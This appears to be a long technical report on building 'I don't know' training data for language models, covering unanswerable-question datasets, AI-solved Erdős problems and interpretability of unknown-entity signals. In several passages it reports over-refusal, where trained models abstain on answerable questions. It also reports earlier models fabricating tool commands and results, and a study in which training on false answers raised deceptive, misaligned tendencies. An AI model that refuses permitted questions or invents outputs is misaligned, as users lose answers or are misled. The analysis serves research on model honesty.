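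Claude Mythos Preview avoided making things up on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts and 93.8% of the missing-context prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on only 26.0% of the missing-tool prompts, and the best earlier result on the missing-context prompts was 80.8%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Earlier models often wrote both a fake command and its fake result, as if a real database had returned it. Mythos Preview instead responded that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. This is a better training target than "I don't know" because it tells the user how to proceed.

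Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs.

None of this shows that training on tasks with inputs removed caused the improvement. According to the summary, the two sets also contain only tasks with missing inputs, so a model that always denied having a tool or an attachment would get a perfect score. A fair test would include the same requests with the file attached or the tool switched on. Training data needs these pairs even more, because a developer may later give the model tools it has learned to say it lacks.

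## Questions that nobody can answer

No human yet knows the answer to "What is dark matter made of?", so a user can't supply the missing information as they could for a maths problem with a deleted number. No training text can contain the answer either, so a developer can use the question as an unknown example without testing the model. However, collections of supposedly unanswerable questions also include many that have an answer or that call for a response other than "I don't know".

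### Why the answer is missing

| Reason | Example | How long the barrier lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost evidence | To what melody did Sappho sing her "Ode to Aphrodite"? | Forever, unless someone finds a record |
| Unsolved problem | What is dark matter made of? | Until someone solves it |
| Random outcome | When will this atom of uranium-238 decay? | Until it decays |
| Chaotic outcome | Will it rain in Paris at noon on 3 May 2031? | Until shortly before that date |
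| Undecidable from given axioms | Is any infinite set larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers? | Forever, under those axioms |
| Taste | Is the sea more beautiful than the mountains? | There is no fact to discover |
| Philosophy | Do people have free will? | Philosophers disagree about whether anything could settle it |

Lost evidence occasionally turns up. Scholars had only fragments of Aristotle's *Constitution of the Athenians* until the British Museum acquired a papyrus copy and published it in 1891.

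Random and chaotic outcomes are unknown only until they happen. In the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when an atom decays. Weather follows physical laws, but tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until a forecast for 2031 is no better than the long-run average. People still know the odds in both cases, so a good response gives them, for example by stating that uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years.

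The question about infinite sets is the continuum hypothesis. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. "I don't know" would leave out this result, so a better target is "The usual axioms don't settle it". Mathematicians could settle the question by adopting a further axiom.

A question can be easy to answer even if it belongs to a class that no single procedure can answer in full, and a builder might mistake it for one that nobody can answer. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Many individual equations are still easy. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5.

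### The first two collections

Several of the earlier experiments used SelfAware, a test set from 2023. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* describes how its researchers collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three annotators, who could use search engines, judged each question independently. The researchers kept the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable.

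They added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. They inferred that models would know the answers because Wikipedia contains them. But GPT-4, the best model they tested, answered only 42.64% of a small sample correctly, so a builder would have to test the model on these questions before using them as examples it can answer.

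*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger collection, Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ). Paid online workers received a category and examples, then wrote 3,437 unknown questions and explained why each had no answer. Three workers then voted on each question's category and could choose "known question". As in SelfAware, the 3,447 known questions came from existing datasets and resembled the unknown ones in meaning.

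The last column gives the response I would use for each category:

| Category | Questions | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 659 | What will be the top-performing stock in 10 years? | Nobody can know this yet |
| Unsolved problem | 437 | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? | Physicists don't know, as of a stated date |
| Controversial | 676 | How do you describe happiness? | An outline of the main views |
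| False assumption | 520 | Why is grass purple? | A correction |
| Counterfactual | 568 | What would India be like if Britain hadn't colonised it? | A reasoned guess, with a warning that it is speculation |
| Ambiguous | 577 | What is the exact weight of a watermelon? | A typical range, or a question about which watermelon |

"Nobody knows" describes only the first two categories, which make up 32% of the unknown questions. The voting is also a weak check on whether a problem is still unsolved. Workers earned 25 cents for a task the researchers expected to take a minute or less, which left no time to search the scientific literature.

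Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama-2 models on KUQ. For an unknown question, the target began "The question may be unknown because" and continued with a worker's explanation. The table gives F1 scores for telling unknown questions from known ones, before and after training.

| Model | KUQ | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.561 → 0.685 | 0.454 → 0.595 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 0.742 → 0.742 | 0.659 → 0.615 |
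| Llama-2 13B | 0.512 → 0.735 | 0.362 → 0.686 |
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 0.545 → 0.788 | 0.469 → 0.739 |

Three of the four models improved on both sets, and accuracy on known questions fell slightly. The scoring compared each response with a list of stock expressions of uncertainty. Every target response for an unknown question began with such an expression, so part of the gain may come from learning to use these expressions. The scores also pool all six categories, so they don't show whether the models learned anything about unsolved problems.

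### When "I don't know" is a poor response

In a random sample of 100 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, sorted by hand, 25 had "no scientific consensus", including whether we are alone in the universe. Another 27 were purely subjective, 23 were philosophical, 15 required speculation about the future, and 10 were maths problems with "too many variables".

The paper's example of an unanswerable maths problem has an answer. John earns $6 from mowing lawns and $18 from weeding, and the question is how long the money would last if he spent $3 or $5 a week. His $24 would last eight weeks at $3 a week and nearly five at $5. All three annotators must have marked this as unanswerable. People also find the labels hard to reproduce. Two volunteers who judged 100 questions from the dataset had an average F1 score of only 84.93%.

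One of the subjective questions is whether you would rather go into space or explore the deepest parts of the sea. "I don't know" doesn't help a user who is trying to choose. A comparison of the two trips would help, and the response could also include a question about what the user enjoys. For the question about free will, a short response could explain that some philosophers think people can choose freely even if earlier causes determine every choice, while others think this is impossible. The builder should first check that the model can recall these positions.

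A target answer should set out several positions only where informed people disagree. If a builder wrote such an answer for the age of the Earth, the model would learn to present a settled question as open.

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* classes both collections as knowledge beyond every model, although it notes that SelfAware's questions often call for personal belief or speculation. Shi and colleagues' model, trained on altered maths problems, refused 99% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions. But if about half of these concern taste or philosophy, as the sample suggests, a model that refuses fewer could be more useful.

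*Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* tested explaining why a question has no answer only on questions that are incomplete, ambiguous, incorrect or about the future, so its experiments don't show how well this works for philosophical questions.

### How "nobody knows" expires

For an unsolved problem, "nobody knows" is true only as of a particular date, and there are many recent examples in mathematics of how quickly it can become false.

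The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website. In August 2026, 652 of the 1,217 problems there were open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned some of the hardest and most interesting ones into 68 conjectures. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

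The oldest of these problems dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The largest number is 50% of 2ⁿ in the first set (8/16) and about 44% in the second (7/16). By 2026, mathematicians had constructed sets that brought this fraction down to about 22%, but nobody knew whether it could get arbitrarily close to zero.

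OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture. The training target "Nobody knows whether Erdős was right" would have been correct in early August 2026 but wrong by 1 September, when Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the result. "I don't know" could still be correct for a model answering from memory. Astra itself succeeded in only two of four attempts, and those two took 27 and 84 hours of working time.

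Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures within the benchmark's limit of $300 per problem, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone. So a quarter of the "nobody knows" labels became wrong in about three months. This rate won't apply to every subject, because AI developers have worked unusually hard on these problems and a question about dark matter may need new experiments.

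Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 problems fully and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so most of the 4,000 presumably remain open.

The evidence for these results varies a great deal:

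| Result | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's 1931 conjecture is false | Epoch verified the Lean proof with a separate checking program | Independently checked |
| The Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | OpenAI published a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues point to a separate replication | Computer-checked, awaiting expert review |
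| No algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions | A 62-page manuscript that relies on two other unconfirmed manuscripts | Claim |
| The results of three withdrawn manuscripts | A sign error invalidated the central argument | Open again |

Epoch's five Astra results are the most secure, because the checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the conjecture Epoch supplied. That conjecture could still be a bad translation of what Erdős asked. Of the 68 formal statements, 50 came from an existing public library and AI wrote the other 18. Bloom reviewed those 18, but Epoch was still seeking further expert review in September.

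About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The results without Lean proofs are unverified until mathematicians have read them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

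A label can also be wrong from the start. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on Bloom's website meant that he didn't know of a solution. A builder who had copied those ten problems would have labelled them "nobody knows" when the answers were already in print, and perhaps in the model's training data.

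### What to record for each question

Five fields would make these labels possible to check and update. Here is a possible record for another problem on the Erdős list:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many colours does it take to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour? |
| Category | Unsolved mathematical problem, possibly undecidable |
| Date checked | August 2026 |
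| Source for the open status | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| Target | As of August 2026, mathematicians knew that the answer was 5, 6 or 7, if the usual axioms settle it. I don't know of a published proof of which is right. |

The target specifies who lacks the answer and refers only to published proofs. "Nobody knows" is riskier because someone may have an unpublished solution. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI announced in September that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems but did not name them. If the claim was true, "nobody knows" was false for those problems for weeks, and dataset builders outside the company could not have found out which ones.

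How often a builder should recheck the record depends on the question's category. Unsolved problems should be rechecked before every training run, but lost evidence can be rechecked less often. A proof that given axioms can't settle a question stays valid. Questions of taste need no date because their target responses contain no claim that anything is unknown.

If a solution has appeared but experts haven't confirmed it, the safest choice is to leave the question out. Once they have confirmed it, any target answer with a claim that no solution has been published needs correcting, even if the model's training data ends before the solution appeared. A bare "I don't know" can stay until the model has had a chance to learn the answer through retraining.

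Bloom's catalogue can also supply answerable questions to pair with the open ones, because 565 of its problems were no longer open in August 2026. These are much closer in style to the open problems than trivia questions are, but the builder would still have to test which of them the model can answer.

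## Combining the families into one training set

A model trained on examples from a single source learns one reason to abstain and one way to word it. Questions the model gets wrong show where its knowledge ends, but they rarely contain false premises. Questions about invented names can cover any subject without showing which real facts the model lacks. Combining the sources fills these gaps, but the builder has to check and update each part separately.

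| Source | Why the label is true | How to check it | Same for every model? | What ends it | Target it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own failures | Repeated attempts give wrong answers | Compare about ten guesses with a reference answer | No | Further training | "I can't recall this reliably" |
| Invented entities | The name refers to nothing real | Search text collections and the web in several spellings | Nearly always | Someone uses the name, or the dataset enters training data | "I have no record of X" |
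| Impossible attributes | The subject's type rules the attribute out | Apply type rules, then look for figurative or fictional readings | Yes | Almost nothing | "A treaty has no boiling point" |
| Events after the data ends | The answer appeared later than the newest training text | Compare the dates and leave a margin | No | Retraining on newer text | "I don't know, and this may be too recent for my training data" |
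| Over-specific queries | Nobody recorded the detail, or the model didn't retain it | Sample guesses and search for a record | Usually | A record turns up, or a larger model memorises it | "I don't know the exact figure" |
| Information removed | More than one answer fits the text | Fill the gap with two values and solve twice | Yes | The user supplies the missing part | "The question doesn't give the distance" |
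| Questions nobody can answer | No human has found out | Consult a dated expert source | Yes | A discovery | "As of August 2026, nobody had published a proof" |

A combined set needs several kinds of target response. For example, a bare "I don't know" would mislead a user who asked for a treaty's boiling point, because it implies that the treaty has one. The developer should also store the source of each example, because some labels need updating after the model is retrained on newer text. The developer then has to sample the model's guesses again and move the cutoff date, but can reuse the maths problems unchanged.

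The labels also have to be consistent about what information the model may use. Trust-Align 3B is a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested it on a benchmark that also gives credit for answers from memory. Correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The trained model abstained on 395 of about 700 answerable questions, and the original model had answered 43.2% of those correctly, or about 170. These lost answers account for nearly all of the fall in accuracy. For many of them, "The documents don't contain the answer" may have been true even though "I don't know" was false. Anyone mixing document-based examples with the seven sources above should word the targets for the document-based examples differently.

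### Shortcuts and the counterparts that remove them

A model can fit correct labels without learning anything about its own ignorance, by using some surface feature that the unknown examples share. Each shortcut calls for answerable questions with the same feature:

| Shortcut | Source that encourages it | Counterpart that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse odd spellings | Invented entities | Rare real names the model knows, such as *Latimeria chalumnae* |
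| Refuse late dates | Events after the data ends | Recent events the model knows, and future dates it can calculate, such as Easter 2030 |
| Reject absurd pairings | Impossible attributes | Odd questions with answers, such as how many hearts an octopus has (three) |
| Refuse exact dates and figures | Over-specific queries | Well-recorded details, such as the date of the first Moon landing |
| Refuse problems that lack a number | Information removed | Problems that don't need the number |
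| Refuse deep-sounding questions | Questions nobody can answer | Settled questions, such as the age of the Earth |
| Refuse a difficult subject | The model's own failures | Questions on that subject that the model can answer |
| Refuse a fixed template | Any | The same template with an answerable subject |

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied a related problem in classifiers that use a model's internal state to predict whether it will answer correctly. They distinguish information about the question, such as its subject, from information about the model, such as whether it has learned the fact. On ParaRel, Llama 3 8B answered nearly all questions correctly in some subjects and almost none in others, so a classifier could do well by recognising the subject. Incomplete reference answers make this worse.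 If the reference lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, and similar marking errors can make a whole category look unknown.

Seo and colleagues estimate how much a classifier uses information about the model by subtracting the score obtainable from the question alone. A builder could adapt this idea by training a simple word-counting classifier to separate unknown examples from answerable ones, then testing it on names it hasn't seen. If it does much better than chance, the set probably contains a shortcut. The classifier should be simple because a capable reader can legitimately tell from the question that a distance is missing or an attribute is impossible.

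Seo and colleagues also object that SelfAware tests reading comprehension instead of self-knowledge, because it labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable whatever the model knows. The objection applies equally to questions with impossible attributes or deleted conditions. It applies less to invented names, because a model needs some sign of whether it has seen a name before to tell a well-made invented name from a rare real one.

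Close counterparts can also do harm by creating the static conflicts that Zhu and colleagues link to over-refusal. A matched pair helps only if the model can distinguish its two questions. For a rare real name, this means keeping the pair only if the model reliably answers the question about that name correctly.

### Eight pairs

The following set covers all seven sources and adds one writing task. It is for a model that cannot search and whose training data ends in October 2025.

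| Source | Unknown example | Target | Answerable counterpart | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own failures | What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | I don't know his birthday. | What is Alan Turing's birthday? | 23 June 1912 |
| Invented entity | When did the conference Methods in Intelligent Human first take place? | I have no record of a conference with that name. | When did the conference Computational Methods in Systems Biology first take place? | 2003 |
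| Impossible attribute | What is the boiling point of the Treaty of Westphalia in degrees Celsius? | A treaty has no boiling point. | What is the boiling point of ethanol in degrees Celsius? | About 78 |
| After the data ends | Who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2026? | I don't know. My training data ends before that tournament was due to start. | Who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2023? | Carlos Alcaraz |
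| Over-specific | What did Isaac Newton eat for supper on 9 March 1692? | I don't know, and I'm not aware of any record of that meal. | What did Samuel Pepys serve for dinner on 4 April 1663? | Rabbit, carp and lobster, among other dishes |
| Information removed | A train runs between two towns at 60 km/h. How long does the journey take? | The question doesn't give the distance. | A train runs 90 km between two towns at 60 km/h. How long does the journey take? | An hour and a half |
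| Nobody can answer | What is dark matter made of? | As of October 2025, physicists didn't know. | What are protons made of? | Quarks, held together by gluons |
| Invented entity, as a task | Write a sentence about the discovery of *Penapis lusitanica*. | I have no record of a species with that name, so I can't describe its discovery. | Write a sentence about the discovery of living *Latimeria chalumnae*. | Marjorie Courtenay-Latimer found the first known specimen in a fishing catch in South Africa in 1938. |

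A small model might not recall the Pepys dinner or when the systems biology conference began, and the builder would then need easier counterparts. The treaty question also needs its second counterpart, a question about the treaty itself, such as what year it was signed (1648).

Eight pairs are enough to show the format but too few to remove the shortcuts. With only one question about Wimbledon in 2026, a model could learn to answer "I don't know" whenever it sees "2026". A real set would need many subjects for each template and many templates for each source.

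### Self-alignment and its successors

*Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for producing such pairs in bulk, called self-alignment. The model generates its own training data for four classes of unknown question: incomplete, futuristic, incorrect and ambiguous.

1. The researchers wrote five pairs for each class. One futuristic pair changes "who was governor of Texas in 2003?" to "who will be the governor of Texas in 2033?"
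2. The model used these pairs as examples to rewrite 5,568 answerable questions, about half of them into incomplete ones.
3. A separate prompt for each class told the model what was wrong with the new question and asked it to explain this in its response. The model also saw the original question.
4. The model scored the difference between the old and new question-and-answer pairs from 0 to 100. Only those above 80 became training data.
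5. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the remaining data, then repeated the process, stopping after three rounds.

They compared pairs in step 4 because a model that can't recognise an unanswerable question can't reliably grade one either. In one of their examples, the question asks whom Marion Bartoli beat in the Wimbledon final, and the rewritten text still contains that player's name. That pair scores 0, so the filter removes it.

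LLaMA-2 7B's average F1 score for separating known from unknown questions rose from 0.43 to 0.63 on QnotA, an existing test set. The gains were largest on futuristic questions (0.36 to 0.70) and ambiguous ones (0.46 to 0.69). On incomplete questions the score reached only 0.54, close to the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing on a balanced set. Vicuna 7B got much better at choosing the right class, but averaged across the classes, it was still wrong about half the time.

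The method used answerable questions as raw material but left them out of the fine-tuning data, so a model could still learn the shortcuts. All five futuristic seed questions concern years from 2033 to 3000, while their answerable counterparts concern 1996 to 2003, so a model could separate them by the year alone. The wording of the test questions also affects scores. Before any training, Vicuna scored 0.33 on QnotA's futuristic questions and 0.90 on those in the researchers' own test set.

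Later pipelines share parts of this plan, though not all of them derive from it. The developers of Phi-4 and SUM used stronger models for the rewriting and kept the answerable originals in the training data. Other researchers began to check the explanation as well as the abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) scores abstaining and giving the right reason separately, and Liang and colleagues made the right reason part of the reward.

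Training targets that include explanations don't prevent over-refusal by themselves. In a variant of their SFT stage, Liang and colleagues added reasoning from DeepSeek-V3 for the problems they otherwise used in RL. The model then refused 63.6% of unanswerable questions with a correct explanation, up from 37.0%, but it correctly answered 47.1% of answerable questions, down from 55.4%.

### Proportions and timing

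The share of unknown examples was about 5% of the pairs in one round of phi-4's preference training, 13% in the HypoTermInstruct experiments, and 30% in Liang and colleagues' RL. The best share depends on the task, so developers have to test several.

*FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes such a test for a banking assistant that answers from retrieved documents. Its developers varied the share of examples with insufficient documents from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. The best balance was at 22%, and above 26% the model missed many more answers that were in the documents.

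*Omni-Persona* (2026) trained a small model by RL to answer questions about particular users. Correct abstention rose from 0.6% with no unanswerable examples to 63.0% when they made up about half of the data, but the model also abstained more often on answerable questions. Large shares can cause this problem without any further benefit. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 80% of the unanswerable problems after training with 10% SUM problems, and about 95% with either 30% or 50%.

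For SFT, a reasonable first set of 10,000 examples might contain 1,500 unknown examples, at least as many counterparts, and ordinary requests for the rest. About half of the unknown examples could come from the model's own failures, because only these show directly where its knowledge stops. This split is a judgement, since nobody appears to have published a test that varies the shares of all seven sources. The ordinary answers also need checking for claims the model can't recall, because the refusals in Becker and colleagues' experiment had almost no effect when the other answers contained only such claims.

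Abstention examples probably work best late in training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that later fine-tuning can erode abstention. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a model that became less honest after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a question-answering set, and largely recovered after 60 training steps on refusal data. The test used false premises, so it doesn't show that 60 steps would restore abstention on obscure facts.

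### Splitting and filtering the data

The test set needs invented names and templates that don't appear in the training set. Otherwise the model can pass by remembering a name or, if only the names are new, by recognising a template.

Suppose a set combines 1,000 names, half real and half invented, with 20 templates. Holding out 200 names and 4 templates divides the 20,000 questions as follows:

| | 16 training templates | 4 held-out templates |
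|---|---|---|
| 800 training names | 12,800 for training | 3,200 to test new templates |
| 200 held-out names | 3,200 to test new names | 800 to test both |

A model that does well on new names but poorly on new templates has probably learned the wording of the questions. Both questions in a pair belong in the same part of the split, and so do names that share distinctive pieces, because a model that has learned to reject "entermolecule chemistry" may recognise "entermolecule physics". Deng and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether any test question resembled one in their original data and found no overlap, but comparing questions one by one can miss a shared template.

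The target answers need a separate filter. A stricter one than HypoTermInstruct's would apply four tests:

- The target claims no more than its source supports, as in the last column of the first table.
- The model being trained can recall every additional fact.
- The stated reason matches the one stored when the builder made the question, such as "distance deleted".
- The wording varies, so that the model doesn't learn one stock phrase.

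The builder should also sample the model's guesses on constructed questions, a test that is easy to skip.

### What a false label costs

The best evidence on false "I don't know" labels comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model stop revealing particular information. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) chose 20 real people whom Llama 3 8B knew well, with 20 questions about each. In one method, they trained the model on refusals such as "I don't know" for these questions and on ordinary answers about 20 other people.

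They then tested the model on a third group of 20 people. Its usefulness score on questions about them fell from 0.61 to 0.00. The score is a harmonic mean, so one measure near zero is enough to bring it down this far, but accuracy on general trivia (TriviaQA) also fell, from 51% to 25%. Accuracy on school-level maths fell by only one point. False labels about 20 people had made the model worse at answering questions about others, even though the training data also included correct answers about an equal number of people.

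The damage was much smaller when Yuan and colleagues directly trained the model to prefer the original answer to a refusal for the people it was meant to remember, with a usefulness score of 0.53 and TriviaQA accuracy of 34%. Phi-4's preference pairs contain a similar comparison, which may help limit the harm from labelling errors. The damage also depends on the number of false labels. In a separate test with fictional authors the model had learned about, the methods did little damage with 40 refusal targets, but most of the methods quickly made the model less useful with 200 or 400.

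A false label might also affect behaviour unrelated to the question. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers that it had reason to disbelieve, in maths, trivia, cooking and sports. The model wrote the wrong answers itself, then rewrote each one three times to make it worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong the answers were, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. In a smaller model's trivia answers, the mildest level puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

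They then asked the trained models unrelated open-ended questions and counted misaligned answers, which show harmful or deceptive tendencies. In maths, the share rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The models wrote wrong answers but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

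An absurd answer differs from a mild error in more than how strongly the model disbelieves it, so this result alone doesn't establish the cause. A second experiment, on 12 news events, is more informative. For each event, the researchers made two training sets with the same false outcome. To make one, they told the model writing the answers to assert the outcome without admitting that it was false. To make the other, they described a coherent world in which the outcome was true. The second set produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and the models trained on it mostly came to believe the false outcome.

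These experiments trained models on false facts, not false "I don't know" labels, so applying the results to abstention is an inference. There is some reason to make it, because a model trained to deny knowledge it has would also produce statements that conflict with what it represents as true. But "I don't know" asserts nothing false about the world, and a model might learn it as caution instead of deceit. The training sets in *Knowingly Wrong* also contained only false answers, whereas a carefully built abstention set would contain few false labels. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that training a model to withhold information may have different effects, but they did not test this. They also left out events after the knowledge cutoff.

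Yuan and colleagues didn't measure misalignment, and no published experiment appears to have measured it for false abstention labels. A simple, direct test would be to train one copy of a model to respond "I don't know" to 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly, and another copy to do so for 1,000 questions that it always gets wrong. Researchers would then compare the copies' answers to unrelated questions.

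If the inference is right, the most harmful false labels are on the questions the model knows best. Repeated sampling almost never produces these labels. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the probability that it fails all ten of ten independent attempts is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Such labels are much more likely to come from constructed questions that nobody has tried on the model, such as an over-specific question with a well-known answer.

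## Whether the training reaches real gaps in knowledge

Users ask about minor politicians, old films and drug side effects, and models get many of these questions wrong. Few users will ask about the imaginary conference Methods in Intelligent Human. Training on constructed examples like this one helps them only if the model then abstains on ordinary questions that it can't answer. This requires the model to have some internal signal that it lacks an answer, and invented names must trigger the same signal as real gaps in its knowledge.

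### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into many directions, with only a few active at a time. They asked the model about real basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got every attribute wrong, and they dropped the rest.

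They then looked for directions that were active on many unknown entities and few known ones, or the reverse. The best ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four types of entity. In the paper's examples, the top "unknown" direction was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the imaginary Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Such directions were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. Made-up names and real ones that the model hasn't learned about seem to trigger the same signal, although the evidence for made-up names is only a handful of examples.

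Changing the signal changed the model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities, and it refused some of them. It refused nearly all of them when the "unknown" direction was added to its activations, and far fewer than at first when the direction was removed from its weights. With the direction added, the model even refused a question about a well-known basketball player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal was also very strong, at about twice the size of the activations.

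The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the direction controlled refusals in the chat model. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses a signal learned in pretraining. If so, "I don't know" targets only have to link that signal to a refusal, not teach the model which names are unfamiliar. Invented names might then work about as well as obscure real ones.

But the signal concerns the entity rather than the particular fact, and a model may know a player's team and birthplace but not his mother's name. Ferrando and colleagues also found directions that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers, but they caution that recognising entities doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

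### Wrong answers about familiar people

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied the errors that such a signal could miss. They gave 12,293 prompts, each asking for a real person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, to the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They grouped the wrong answers by how much each depended on what the model had learned about the person.

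A model that has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston is making a blind guess if it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". If the model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, it is using a real association, because he lived there and the two names often appear together. The paper calls these errors "unassociated" and "associated" hallucinations, but the names "blind guesses" and "association errors" are easier to tell apart.

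To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. They counted an error as an association error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as a blind guess otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 7,381 blind guesses and 1,406 association errors, so about one error in six was an association error. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must also fall below the average, so some of the "blind guesses" probably rest on associations too.

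The types of error varied with the person's popularity, measured by monthly views of their Wikipedia page. For the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were blind guesses and 1% were association errors. For the most popular group, 34% were blind guesses, still more than twice the 14% that were association errors. Cheang and colleagues point out that association errors may be common in practice because people often ask about popular subjects.

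The next table shows how well several methods separated each type of error from correct answers in Llama. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Blind guesses | Association errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the activations at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Classifier on attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
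| Classifier on the activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five responses | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The internal measurements suggest why. When the model recalls a fact correctly, its early layers gather information about the person, its middle layers pass this to the end of the prompt, and its upper layers pick out the answer. These steps were about as strong for association errors as for correct answers. For blind guesses, little information reached the end of the prompt. The activations there looked similar from one guess to another, and the model spread its probability over many possible names.

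The last row of the table matters for dataset builders because they can't always compare the model's answer with a reference answer. For questions without one, such as the question about Newton's supper, they can only check whether the model's repeated guesses agree. This check catches most blind guesses but misses many association errors, in which the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

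### Training on each type of error

Cheang and colleagues then trained one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced blind guesses, and another to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced association errors. They also trained both copies on 1,000 questions with the model's own correct answers. The test used 200 questions of each type.

The copy trained on blind guesses refused 82% of new questions of that type, 28% of the questions that had produced association errors, and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly. So when the model had strong associations with a person, it refused about as often whether its answer would have been right or wrong. The copy trained on association errors refused only 33% of new questions of its own type and 23.5% of those that had produced blind guesses.

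The exact percentages may not carry over to other models, because Cheang and colleagues started from a base model and trained a small set of added weights for one pass through the data. But Mistral showed a similar pattern, and the detection scores would predict the same gap.

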